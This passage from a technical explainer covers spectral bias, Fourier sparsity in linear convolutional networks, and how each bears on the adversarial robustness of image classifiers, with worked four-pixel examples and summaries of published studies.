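In photographs, power falls steeply with frequency. If it is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, which is roughly right for natural images, a wave with 2 cycles across the picture has 25 times the power of a wave with 10 cycles, and its weight converges about 25 times as fast. He and colleagues expect networks to learn low image frequencies first on most real data sets for a similar reason, although they take their rule from Pinson and colleagues, who derived it for linear convolutional networks.

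This order of learning doesn't require either result. The model is linear throughout, so it has no higher response frequencies to learn. Training doesn't favour Fourier sparsity either, because it ends at β*, which may use every frequency. The order also doesn't affect how much the finished model relies on a frequency. If a frequency has high power but doesn't help predict the label, training quickly brings its weight close to zero.

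The effect shares its mathematics with spectral bias. In both cases, the error along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix H shrinks at a rate set by the eigenvalue. For a linear model, Hᵢⱼ is the inner product of training images i and j, and the eigenvalues measure how much the data vary along different patterns. For a wide ReLU network with evenly spread inputs, the eigenvalues depend on response frequency. Some researchers use "spectral bias" for the general rule that components with large eigenvalues are learned first. "Spectral" then refers to the spectrum of eigenvalues, which need not involve a Fourier transform.

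### An example from diffusion models

Wang and Pehlevan (2025) use the term this way in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*. They study diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The network in such a model is a denoiser, which receives a noisy image and must return the clean one.

For a linear denoiser, Wang and Pehlevan solved the training equations exactly. Along a pattern in which the clean images have variance λ, the noisy inputs have variance λ + σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. The error in the weights after training time t is then proportional to

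exp(−2η(λ + σ²)t).

With σ² = 1, the error shrinks 50 times as fast along a pattern of variance 99 as along one of variance 1. The error shrinks at about the same slow rate along all patterns with variances far below σ².

In a fully connected denoiser, these patterns are the principal components of the data, the perpendicular directions along which the images vary independently. In a convolutional denoiser with a full-width filter, the patterns are the waves of the DFT, and λ is the variance at each image frequency. Because the filter applies the same weights at all N positions, every rate is N times as high, but the order stays the same.

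The model generates an image by applying its denoisers for all noise levels in turn. Wang and Pehlevan found that the training time needed for generated images to approach the correct variance along a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to that variance, so a pattern with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. The outline of a face varies much more than its fine texture and therefore appears earlier in training. They suggest that this may explain why generated images often contain wrong details, such as malformed finger joints.

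Nonlinear fully connected networks followed the prediction closely on artificial Gaussian data, where learning time grew as 1/λ raised to a power between 1.05 and 1.13. On small photographs of faces, the exponent was 0.48 for patterns whose variance had to grow during training and 0.35 for those whose variance had to shrink, so a pattern with a tenth of the variance took only two to three times as long to learn.

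The order almost vanished in convolutional U-Nets, the usual networks for generating images. The variances that had to grow did so together, and early samples contained locally coherent patches instead of the outlines of faces. Wang and Pehlevan think the small filters are the likely cause, since they tie many image frequencies together. Networks with 4 channels learned the patterns more nearly in sequence than networks with 128. This result comes from denoisers rather than classifiers, but it is a reason to doubt that the power spectrum of photographs always makes practical convolutional networks learn low image frequencies first.

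Wang and Pehlevan summarise the U-Net result by writing that "spectral bias is essentially absent". They measured how the order of learning depends on the variance of the data, so their result does not conflict with the spectral bias that Xu and colleagues measured in a deep convolutional classifier. A reader who takes the phrase to be about response frequency would see a conflict. Wang and Pehlevan do little to prevent this misreading, because they cite Rahaman and colleagues on spectral bias in regression and Gunasekar and colleagues on linear networks as background to the same theory.

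### How to tell which frequency a paper means

It usually takes three questions to find out: what did the researchers transform, over which domain, and at what point in training did they look? The answers for some of the works above are:

| Work | Object transformed | Domain | Point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunasekar and colleagues | Weight vector | Pixel positions | Limit of unlimited training |
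| Xu and colleagues | Labels and network outputs | Space of all images | During training |
| Tancik and colleagues | Network output, as a function of position | Pixel positions, which are also the input space | During training |
| Chakrabarty and Maji | Output picture | Pixel positions | During training |
| Wang and Pehlevan, full-width convolution | Filter and training images | Pixel positions | During training |
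| Gavrikov and Keuper | Test images | Pixel positions | After training |

Some experiments involve both kinds of frequency. In Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' experiment with striped patterns, the label noise had a response frequency, which they held fixed, and an image frequency, which they varied. The result therefore concerns image frequency, even though the paper's title, *Spectral Bias in Practice*, suggests response frequency.

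## What does Fourier sparsity imply for adversarial vulnerability?

Fourier sparsity makes a linear classifier harder to fool when the attacker's perturbation is limited in some norms, and easier to fool when it is limited in others. Because the classifier is linear, we can calculate the effect exactly.

### From the norm of a perturbation to a robust radius

A perturbation δ changes a linear predictor's score by ⟨β, δ⟩, whatever the image. If the attacker may use any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the largest possible change is ε times

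‖β‖\* = max ⟨β, δ⟩ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

This quantity is the dual norm of β, and it takes a different form for each norm of δ:

- Under a pixel-ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every pixel by ε. The best choice follows the sign of each weight and changes the score by ε·Σ|βₚ|, so the dual norm is ℓ1.
- Under a pixel-ℓ1 limit, the attacker does best to spend the whole budget on the pixel with the largest weight, so the dual norm is ℓ∞.
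- Under an ℓ2 limit, the best δ is parallel to β, and the dual norm is again ℓ2.
- Because ⟨β, δ⟩ = ⟨β̂, δ̂⟩, the same reasoning works over frequencies. The dual of Fourier-ℓ∞ is Fourier-ℓ1, and the dual of Fourier-ℓ1 is Fourier-ℓ∞.

An image x with label y keeps its correct classification as long as its margin y⟨β, x⟩ is greater than ε‖β‖\*. Its robust radius is therefore

y⟨β, x⟩ / ‖β‖\*,

the margin divided by the dual norm. Doubling β doubles both, so only the direction of β matters.

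If we scale β so that the smallest margin in the training set is 1, the least robust training image has radius 1/‖β‖\*. So a training procedure that minimises a norm of β while keeping every margin at least 1 also maximises robustness to perturbations measured in the corresponding dual norm.

### Maximal robustness without adversarial training

In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) applied this equivalence, from a 2009 textbook on robust optimisation, to Gunasekar and colleagues' result on gradient descent. They call a classifier maximally robust if it classifies every training image correctly under all perturbations up to size ε, for the largest ε that any classifier of its kind can achieve. A two-layer linear convolutional network converges to the β with the smallest ‖β̂‖₁, so it is maximally robust, among linear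 classifiers, to perturbations bounded in Fourier-ℓ∞ norm, which means that no DFT coefficient of δ may exceed ε in magnitude. The network gets this robustness without training on perturbed images.

Faghri and colleagues point out that their result "does not distinguish between low and high frequencies". The Fourier-ℓ∞ norm applies the same limit at every frequency, so a network that depends only on the finest pattern in an image can be just as robust in this sense as one that depends only on average brightness.

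The choice of optimiser can have a similar effect in a one-layer linear model. Ordinary gradient descent maximises robustness in ℓ2. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, maximises robustness in pixel-ℓ∞. Sign gradient descent, which changes all the weights by equal amounts, maximises robustness in pixel-ℓ1.

A maximally robust classifier can still have a small radius. If two training images from different classes are a distance r apart, no classifier can give both of them a radius above r/2, because the midpoint can belong to only one class. For example, the images (3.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (1, 2.5, 0, 2.5) are 4 apart in Fourier-ℓ∞ norm. The predictor that the convolutional network learns from them, (1/4, −1/4, 1/4, −1/4), has a Fourier-ℓ1 norm of 1/2 and gives both images a radius of 2, the maximum possible. If the images were 0.04 apart,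 the maximally robust classifier would have a radius of at most 0.02.

### Robust radii for the four-pixel image

With x = (3.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5) as the only training image, the fully connected network learns the weights x/15 and the convolutional network learns (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Both give x a score of 1, so each network's adversarial radius is one divided by the dual norm of its weights. For example, in Fourier-ℓ∞ the dual norms are 7/15 for the fully connected network and 1/3 for the convolutional one, so the radii are 2.14 and 3.

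| Norm of δ | Fully connected | Convolutional | Best linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-ℓ∞ | 2.14 | 3 | 3 |
| ℓ2 | 3.87 | 3 | 3.87 |
| Fourier-ℓ1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Pixel-ℓ∞ | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Pixel-ℓ1 | 4.29 | 6 | 6 |

The last column is the norm of x itself. Subtracting the whole image leaves only zeros, which every linear predictor scores as 0, so no radius can be larger. (The rows use different units, so only comparisons within a row make sense.)

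The convolutional network is more robust in two of the five norms and less robust in three. Every value in its column is the size of the same perturbation, which darkens every pixel by 1.5. This lowers the sum of the pixels from 6 to 0, which brings the score to the decision boundary. The perturbation has a pixel-ℓ∞ norm of 1.5, a pixel-ℓ1 norm of 6 and a norm of 3 in the other three rows. No perturbation with a smaller norm reaches the boundary, whichever of the five norms is used.

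**Pixel-ℓ∞ and pixel-ℓ1.** A predictor concentrated on one frequency is spread over all the pixels. Under a pixel-ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every pixel a little, and because the convolutional network has a weight of 1/6 on each pixel, every change affects the output equally. The fully connected network puts most of its weight on the first pixel and hardly responds to the second and fourth, so changing those two achieves little. Under a pixel-ℓ1 limit, the attacker does best by changing the pixel with the largest weight, which is 0.23 in the fully connected network and 0.17 in the convolutional one.

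**Fourier-ℓ∞ and Fourier-ℓ1.** The positions are reversed when the limit applies to frequencies. A Fourier-ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change all four coefficients, but the convolutional network ignores three of them. The fully connected network uses all four, so an attack succeeds by changing each by 2.14. A Fourier-ℓ1 limit caps the total change across the coefficients. The convolutional network's score depends on only one coefficient, so the attacker can put the whole change there.

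The best Fourier-ℓ∞ attack on the fully connected network is also the best pixel-ℓ1 attack. It lowers every DFT coefficient by 2.14, which is the same as lowering the first pixel by 4.29 and leaving the others unchanged.

### The same radii at the highest frequency

None of this depends on the learned frequency being low. If x′ = (3.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5) replaces x, every second weight of both predictors changes sign. The scores and pixel norms don't change, and the DFT coefficients only change places, so all fifteen numbers in the table stay the same.

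The attacker now has to subtract 1.5·(1, −1, 1, −1) from the image, because darkening the whole image by 1.5 no longer changes the convolutional network's score. For any Fourier-sparse linear network, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is a multiple of β, so it contains the same few frequencies as the predictor. It looks smooth if those frequencies are low and grainy if they are high.

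### How much does Fourier sparsity cost in pixel-ℓ∞?

Most image experiments limit the attacker in pixel-ℓ∞, where the convolutional network in the example did worse. A short calculation shows how general this is. Suppose that K of the D coefficients of β are non-zero. Each pixel weight is a sum of K waves, which gives

|βₚ| ≤ ‖β̂‖₁/√D ≤ √(K/D)·‖β‖₂.

Since ‖β‖₂² is at most the largest weight times ‖β‖₁, it follows that ‖β‖₁ ≥ √(D/K)·‖β‖₂, and therefore

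pixel-ℓ∞ radius ≤ √(K/D) × ℓ2 radius.

If a predictor has ten nonzero Fourier coefficients and its inputs have 784 pixels, its pixel-ℓ∞ radius is at most about a ninth of its ℓ2 radius. The two radii are equal for a predictor that depends on a single pixel.

This puts convolutional networks at only a small disadvantage in most cases, because a fully connected network rarely learns to depend on a single pixel. If its weights look like independent draws from a normal distribution, its pixel-ℓ∞ radius is about 1/22 of its ℓ2 radius at 784 pixels, a smaller ratio than the ceiling for ten frequencies. Fourier sparsity rules out the predictors that are unusually robust in pixel-ℓ∞, but this matters only for data where a few pixels are enough to tell the classes apart.

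Sparsity over pixels has the opposite effect. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* applies the dual-norm formula to classifiers whose features each combine only a few pixels. Sparse features lower the dual norms, which enlarges the guaranteed radii. Sparse features still withstood attacks better than dense ones when a small nonlinear network replaced the linear classifier on top. Whether sparse weights are more robust therefore depends on the basis in which they are sparse.

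Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, studied the extreme case of a shift-invariant linear classifier, which can use only the flat pattern, so β̂ has a single non-zero coefficient. Their example has two training images, a white dot and a black dot on a grey background. Each image lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the best boundary, but requiring shift invariance reduces this to 1/√D for D pixels, or 0.036 for 784 pixels. In trained networks, the distances were near 1 for fully connected networks and near 1/√D for shift-invariant convolutional ones. The single frequency here comes from the architecture rather than the implicit bias of gradient descent, but the geometry is the same as in the ℓ2 row of the table.

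### Which few-pixel attacks does the guarantee cover?

Every coefficient of δ̂ is a sum of the pixel changes, each multiplied by a complex number of absolute value 1 and by 1/√D. The sum is largest when nothing cancels, so

|δ̂ₘ| = (1/√D)·|Σₚ δₚ e^(−2πi·mp/D)| ≤ (1/√D)·Σₚ |δₚ|,

or ‖δ̂‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₁/√D. If every training image has a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius of at least ε, then no perturbation with a pixel-ℓ1 norm below ε√D can change the decision on any of them. In the four-pixel example this limit is 3 × 2 = 6, exactly the pixel-ℓ1 radius in the table.

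For a 28 by 28 image with pixel brightness between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.5, the limit on the pixel-ℓ1 norm is 14. The guarantee then covers any change to 13 pixels, even from black to white, but if the attacker changes every pixel equally, it covers only changes of up to about 0.018 per pixel.

The inequality shows that a perturbation with a small pixel-ℓ1 norm stays below the network's robust radius in every frequency. Faghri and colleagues describe this case in a confusing way. They correctly observe that a perturbation must exceed the robust radius in at least one frequency to fool the network, but then write that perturbations with a small pixel-ℓ1 norm, which change only a few pixels, satisfy this condition. Read literally, this means that few-pixel perturbations are the dangerous ones.

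Faghri's thesis rewords the remark in terms of the number of changed pixels and adds that a perturbation can be sparse over pixels and dense over frequencies. This is true, but a perturbation that is dense over frequencies can still be small at each one. Of all perturbations with a given ℓ2 length, a change to a single pixel has the smallest Fourier-ℓ∞ norm, because it divides its length equally among all the frequencies. A perturbation of a few pixels can still exceed the limit if the changes are big enough, but exceeding the limit is necessary for success, not sufficient. For example, adding any amount of the fastest pattern to the image leaves the score of the convolutional network trained on x unchanged.

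### Experiments on synthetic data

To test the prediction, Faghri and colleagues drew training points from a 100-dimensional Gaussian distribution and labelled them with a random linear rule. They used between about 3 and 100 points, so the data were separable. They estimated each trained model's radius by applying increasingly large adversarial perturbations to the training points until the model misclassified one, then compared the estimate with the exact optimum from a convex solver.

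Adding a small Fourier-ℓ1 penalty to the loss of a linear model gave nearly the optimal Fourier-ℓ∞ radius. The two-layer convolutional network, which had no penalty, approached the same radius more slowly and ended with a small gap, which Faghri's thesis later investigated. For the pixel norms, each optimiser did best against the attack paired with it in the theory. The differences between optimisers were larger with fewer training points, which makes sense because more predictors fit a smaller training set.

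The four-pixel image shows how slow convergence affects the radius. If both layers start with every DFT coefficient equal to 0.1, the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius is 1.75 at the start and 2.80 by the time the score reaches 10, against a limit of 3. Starting from 0.001 instead gives 2.99 at the same score. With the larger starting weights, the pixel-ℓ∞ radius falls from 3.5 to 1.67 over the same training, approaching a limit of 1.5. (It starts high only because of the choice of starting weights, since equal coefficients at every frequency add up to a predictor that depends only on the first pixel.) Training longer therefore makes this network more robust in the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm but less robust in the pixel-ℓ∞ norm.

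### The Fourier-ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers

Faghri and colleagues also used the theory to design an attack. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, takes its DFT, keeps the phase of each coefficient and sets every amplitude to ε. The inverse DFT then gives the perturbation. One such step is optimal for a linear model, and the attacker repeats it for a nonlinear network. The attacker can also restrict the perturbation to a chosen frequency band by setting a separate amplitude limit for each frequency.

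They ran the attack on about 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, and recorded the largest ε that lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point. By this measure, networks trained only on ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur, did about as well as networks trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks. At ε = 20/255, every classifier's accuracy was close to zero. The perturbations were concentrated around details of the object, whereas pixel-ℓ∞ perturbations look like noise across the whole image. On a network with standard training, attacks confined to low image frequencies needed a much larger ε than attacks confined to high frequencies.

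These results do not test the theorem, which concerns linear networks and predicts no difference between low and high frequencies. For a nonlinear network, the radius formula still works with the gradient of the score at x in place of β, but only if the network is linear all the way from x to the boundary. A given ε is also not equally strict in the two norms. On one colour channel of a 32 by 32 image, a Fourier-ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker turn a single pixel from black to white, because 32 × 8/255 is about 1, whereas the same limit in pixel-ℓ∞ lets each pixel change by only about 3% of that range. This helps explain why the Fourier attack can concentrate on details, and it raises some doubt about whether a small Fourier-ℓ∞ norm means that people won't notice the change.

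### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers only the training images. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) examines how well robustness carries over from training to test data in linear models. Under pixel-ℓ∞ attacks, the predictor with the largest radius on the training set is the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. It has the lower error bound when only a few pixels determine the true label. But when the label depends on many pixels and each image has only a few non-zero pixels, the predictor with the smallest ℓ2 norm has the lower bound, even though its radius on the training set is smaller. If the same reasoning holds over frequencies, the convolutional network's advantage in Fourier-ℓ∞ could disappear on new images when the label depends on many frequencies and each image contains only a few.

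The data must also be linearly separable. Otherwise every linear predictor misclassifies some training image even without an attack, so there is no positive ε to maximise. Faghri and colleagues consider allowing some errors, but this brings back the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that their definition was meant to avoid.

The result also depends on the convergence assumptions behind the Fourier-sparsity theorem. For two layers and a single training image, Yun and colleagues proved the same limit under gradient flow without assuming convergence, given a condition on the starting weights. With more images, they still need to assume that the gradient with respect to β converges in direction. An earlier version of their paper claimed to avoid this assumption, but they withdrew the claim because of an error in the proof.

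This guarantee does not extend to networks with more than two layers. Their penalty ‖β̂‖_{2/L} is not a norm, so it cannot be the dual of one, and the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues guarantees only a stationary point. For the image x, the stationary predictors that use a single pattern have Fourier-ℓ∞ radii of 3 (flat), 2 (fastest) and 1 (slow wave). The three-layer network that converged to the fastest pattern is therefore less robust in this norm than the fully connected network, whose radius is 2.14.

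## What does spectral bias imply for adversarial vulnerability?

Spectral bias does not necessarily protect a classifier against small perturbations. The clearest counterexample is a linear classifier, which has no high response frequencies and can still be very easy to fool. We might expect protection because a single wave of fixed amplitude changes more slowly as its input moves when its frequency is lower, but this link between frequency and sensitivity does not hold for whole classifiers. Xu and colleagues also make this link when they give adversarial examples as a possible effect of high response frequencies.

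### From response frequency to slope

The wave a·sin(k·x) is steepest where it crosses zero, and its slope there is a|k|. For a sum of waves the slopes add up at worst, which gives

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ (Σⱼ aⱼ|kⱼ|) · ‖δ‖₂.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is its steepest slope. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes it as the worst-case sensitivity of a network's outputs to small input changes. If an image's score is a distance M from the threshold, no perturbation shorter than M divided by the Lipschitz constant can change the decision. This length is the exact ℓ2 radius for a linear predictor, but only a lower bound on the radius for other functions.

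Low frequencies with moderate amplitudes guarantee some robustness. Rahaman and colleagues proved that a ReLU network needs steep slopes or many flat pieces to have a strong high-frequency component, but a network without such components can still have steep slopes.

### Small waves with steep slopes

Suppose one wave has amplitude 0.05 and |k| = 50, and another has amplitude 1 and |k| = 1. The first wave is steeper, with a maximum slope of 2.5 compared with 1 for the second. But the first wave's output stays between −0.05 and 0.05, so no perturbation can change it by more than 0.1.

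A wave can change by at most 2a·sin(|k|t/2) over a distance t of up to half a wavelength, and by at most 2a over any longer distance.

| Length of perturbation | Largest change, fast wave | Largest change, slow wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| 3.14 | 0.1 | 2 |

The fast wave has the larger effect only for perturbations shorter than 0.1. If flipping the label takes a change of 0.5 in the score, the fast wave alone cannot flip it at any length, while the slow wave can with a perturbation of length 0.51. Adding the fast wave to the slow one lowers the required length to 0.40 at best. For an image whose score is only 0.05 from the threshold, a length of 0.02 is enough with the fast wave, compared with 0.05 with the slow one.

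Weak, fast components therefore matter mainly for images already close to the boundary, unless there are many such components. Twenty of these waves whose peaks line up can move the output by 2, as much as the slow wave can.

To judge robustness, we also have to compare the slope with the margins, because lengthening β, as training with an exponential loss does, makes a linear classifier steeper without changing any of its decisions.

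### Vulnerability without high response frequencies

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks behave too much like linear functions. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

The best pixel-ℓ∞ attack on a linear predictor changes its score by ε‖β‖₁, which equals εmD if the D weights have average magnitude m. The limit ε on each pixel stays the same as D grows, but the small changes add up. With weights of ±0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score can change by 0.25 for a 784-pixel image and by 47 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values.

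Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the typical change in score is only εm√D, which is 0.009 for the small image and 0.12 for the large one. The attacker changes the score √D times as much as random noise typically does, which is 28 times for the small image and 388 times for the large one, so a classifier can tolerate visible noise and still fail on a perturbation that nobody would notice.

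The growth of ‖β‖₁ with D does not by itself imply vulnerability, because the margins can also grow with D. If every pixel carries equally strong evidence about the class, the margin and ‖β‖₁ grow together and the radius does not change. A linear classifier is fragile when it combines many pixels that are each only weak evidence of the class.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. The most damaging perturbation with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read the perturbed digits. They then attacked nonlinear networks as though they were linear, using the fast gradient sign method, which moves each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This single step caused 89.4% error on the MNIST test images in a maxout network, whose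 units output the largest of several weighted sums. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, giving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

The success of such a crude attack suggests that the networks are close to linear over the distance an attack moves an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their adversarial versions lie in different linear regions of the network's function, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The finding rules out exact linearity, but the number of regions crossed is weak evidence of how much the slope changes between them, and if the changes are small, the linear formula is still a good approximation. In any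 case, the logistic regression model is exactly linear and still vulnerable, so low response frequency cannot be sufficient for robustness.

The same problem affects slow waves that are not linear, since a wave that varies slowly with Euclidean distance may vary quickly under an attack that can change every pixel. Under a pixel-ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker can change k·x by up to ε‖k‖₁. If |k| = 1 and k has equal magnitude on all 784 pixels, then ‖k‖₁ = 28, and ε = 8/255 is enough to change sin(k·x) by 0.85, out of a total range of 2. On the colour photograph, the attacker can shift the wave by nearly two full cycles under the same limit.

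### Mislabelled images and the end of training

Spectral bias describes the order in which a network learns, but attackers usually target a network that has finished training. By then it may have fitted high response frequencies too, including some that come from labelling errors. Suppose a picture of a cat is labelled "dog" and lies among many correctly labelled cats. A network that fits every label must change its output from "cat" to "dog" and back within a short distance. Any cat picture close enough to the mislabelled one then has an adversarial example.

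Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this into a theorem. In a simple version, the images fall into N equally common clusters of radius ρ, each containing only one true class, and each training label is wrong with probability η. The chance that a given cluster contains no mislabelled image among m training images is

(1 − η/N)^m ≈ e^(−ηm/N).

With m = (N/η)·ln(N/δ) training images, every cluster contains a mislabelled one with probability at least 1 − δ. Every image then lies within 2ρ of a mislabelled image that the classifier has fitted. For 100 clusters, 1% wrong labels and 95% certainty, m is about 76,000. The test error can still be near zero, because the classifier only has to be wrong at the mislabelled points.

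Sanyal and colleagues saw this gap between test error and adversarial error in a small experiment. They took one 0 and one 1 from MNIST, made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to them, and flipped some of the labels. With strong pixel noise, the adversarial error rose sharply over a range of flip rates where the test error stayed close to zero. With weak pixel noise, the network could not fit the wrong labels, and both errors stayed low.

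We would expect this timing from spectral bias. By iteration 20 the network classified the clean data correctly and had few adversarial examples. By iteration 160 it had also fitted the wrong labels and had many more adversarial examples, most of them close to mislabelled images in the network's last hidden layer. Rahaman and colleagues' networks likewise fitted high-frequency label noise only after they had learned the digits. Sanyal and colleagues did not measure response frequency, but they conclude that stopping training early can reduce vulnerability by preventing the network from fitting the noise.

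Stopping early can also prevent a network from fitting correctly labelled but unusual images, because these need high response frequencies too. Adversarial training has a similar effect. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, a normally trained network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels, but it still fitted most of the several thousand wrong labels. On real data, adversarially trained networks also failed to fit rare but correctly labelled images, which Sanyal and colleagues say partly explains their lower accuracy.

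Fitting noise can make a model vulnerable to adversarial attacks even when the true function is robust. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows this for models that fit noisy data exactly and still predict well.

### How smoothness can widen the damage

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about clusters. They proved that for any bounded distribution of inputs, a classifier that fits enough noisy labels is vulnerable to attack on at least a quarter of the data. But for MNIST and a pixel-ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, they estimate that this requires more than 10⁷⁸⁴ images, although experiments show the effect with 50,000.

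No better general theorem is available either. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a case in which a classifier fits exponentially many noisy labels and stays robust on almost all the data. The classifier is wrong only very close to each mislabelled point, and in high dimensions very few images lie that close to any of those points.

Real networks evidently don't behave like that classifier, and spectral bias may be why. An error confined to a tiny region requires extremely high response frequencies, so a network biased towards lower frequencies will tend to fit a wrong label with a wider bump. If the bump has radius w and the attacker can move an image by ρ, every image within w + ρ of the mislabelled point is exposed. In ten dimensions, a bump with w = ρ exposes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the volume that an isolated error would. On this view, spectral bias makes a network fit noise later, but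 each wrong label it does fit exposes more images.

Paleka and Sanyal make a related argument about inductive bias in general. In their example, the data lie on a line in the plane. A classifier that can use tiny intervals on the line can fit label noise with almost no added vulnerability, while one restricted to broad regions just off the line leaves a constant share of the data vulnerable. Their theorem shows that such a bias can increase adversarial vulnerability, but it doesn't establish that the bias is what makes trained networks vulnerable.

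Label noise seems to cause little of the ordinary vulnerability on CIFAR-10. Paleka and Sanyal trained a network on labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. The network fitted these labels and was still almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. Random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. The annotators mostly mislabelled atypical images, which probably have few neighbours that a wrong label could make vulnerable.

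### Robust features and large eigenvalues

Label noise is not the only thing that networks learn late. The kernel account splits the output of a wide, fully trained network into one function for each eigenvector vᵢ of the matrix H:

fᵢ(x) = (⟨vᵢ, y⟩/λᵢ) · Σⱼ vᵢⱼ K(x, xⱼ),

where K is the neural tangent kernel, xⱼ are the training images and y is the list of labels. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, call these functions features. They measured how well each one classified new images by itself, and how well it did so after a fast gradient sign attack aimed at that feature.

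For kernels of both fully connected and convolutional networks, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. On CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and planes, one seemed to respond to an image's dominant colour and another to horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues also predicted the class, but they were not robust to small perturbations and looked like random patterns to a person. Since a network fits the components with large eigenvalues first, it learns robust features early and adds useful but fragile ones later. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that the robust features correspond to low frequencies "in function space", meaning low response frequencies.

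They did not measure response frequency, and the same pattern appears in linear models, which have no high response frequencies. Each feature of a linear model's kernel is a multiple of ⟨uᵢ, x⟩, where uᵢ is one of the perpendicular directions in which the images vary independently. The distance from an image to this feature's boundary is |⟨uᵢ, x⟩|, and its root mean square over n training images is √(λᵢ/n). A feature whose mean square is 100 has a typical ℓ2 radius of 10, and one whose mean square is 1 has a radius of 1. The model learns the first 100 times as fast, simply because the data vary more in that direction.

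Response frequency does produce the pattern for a wide ReLU network with inputs spread evenly around a circle. A wave with k cycles crosses zero every π/k along the circle, so no input is further than π/(2k) from a boundary. The eigenvalues fall roughly as 1/k², so the radius is again roughly proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue. For photographs, either mechanism or both could make the leading features robust.

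Tsilivis and Kempe built classifiers from the kernels using only the robust features and found that, in general, these classifiers could not get useful accuracy without losing robustness. Stopping training early is a gradual version of the same approach, so it probably has similar limits.

Adversarial training changes the features themselves. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the matrix H while training a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a setting in which H does not stay constant. Under adversarial training, H changed faster at first and stabilized sooner than under standard training, and its 20 largest eigenvalues made up a larger share of the total. If the top features are again the robust ones, adversarial training strengthens the bias toward components with large eigenvalues and also improves those components.

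### Does robustness need more complex functions?

Spectral bias would hinder robustness if robust classifiers had to be more complex than fragile ones. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers disagreed about this. Some pointed out that a small Lipschitz constant guarantees robustness, while others argued that a robust model must be more complex than an ordinary one.

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs a task in which robust classification requires a complex classifier. The label y is 1 or −1, and each of n coordinates equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. Adding up the coordinates gives an accurate linear classifier. With n = 40,000, the sum has an average of 800 in the right direction and a standard deviation of about 200, so it errs on about one input in 30,000. But each coordinate contributes 0.02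 on average, so an attacker who shifts every coordinate by slightly more than that can move a typical input across the decision boundary. Changing the weights doesn't help. For any weights β, the average score in the right direction is at most 0.02‖β‖₁, and an attacker who can shift each coordinate by up to ε can change the score by ε‖β‖₁.

Rounding every coordinate to 1 or −1 before adding them up protects against any attack with ε below 1. The rounding function jumps at zero, so it has components at arbitrarily high response frequencies. A preference for low response frequencies would favour the vulnerable linear sum.

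The task doesn't require a jump. We can replace the rounding with a ramp that doubles each coordinate and cuts the result off at 1 and −1, which a small ReLU network can compute. An attack with ε = 0.5 has no effect, because a coordinate that falls from 1 to 0.5 still gives an output of 1. The attacker now needs an ε of about 0.52 on a typical input, 26 times as much as for the linear sum. The ramp is robust even though its maximum slope is twice that of the linear function, because it is flat where the data are and steep only in between.

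This largely reconciles the two views. A Lipschitz constant that is small relative to the margins is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, and a robust function can be complex overall yet smooth near every image. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured a similar pattern in more accurate CIFAR-10 networks, whose outputs varied less within classes and more between them, but they did not test those networks against attacks.

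In Nakkiran's second construction, robust classification requires far more complexity. One coordinate reveals the label but is so faint that an attacker can erase it, and the remaining coordinates determine the label only through a function that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier can use the faint coordinate, but a robust one has to compute that function. Both constructions prove that such tasks can exist, but they are not evidence that image classification is one of them.

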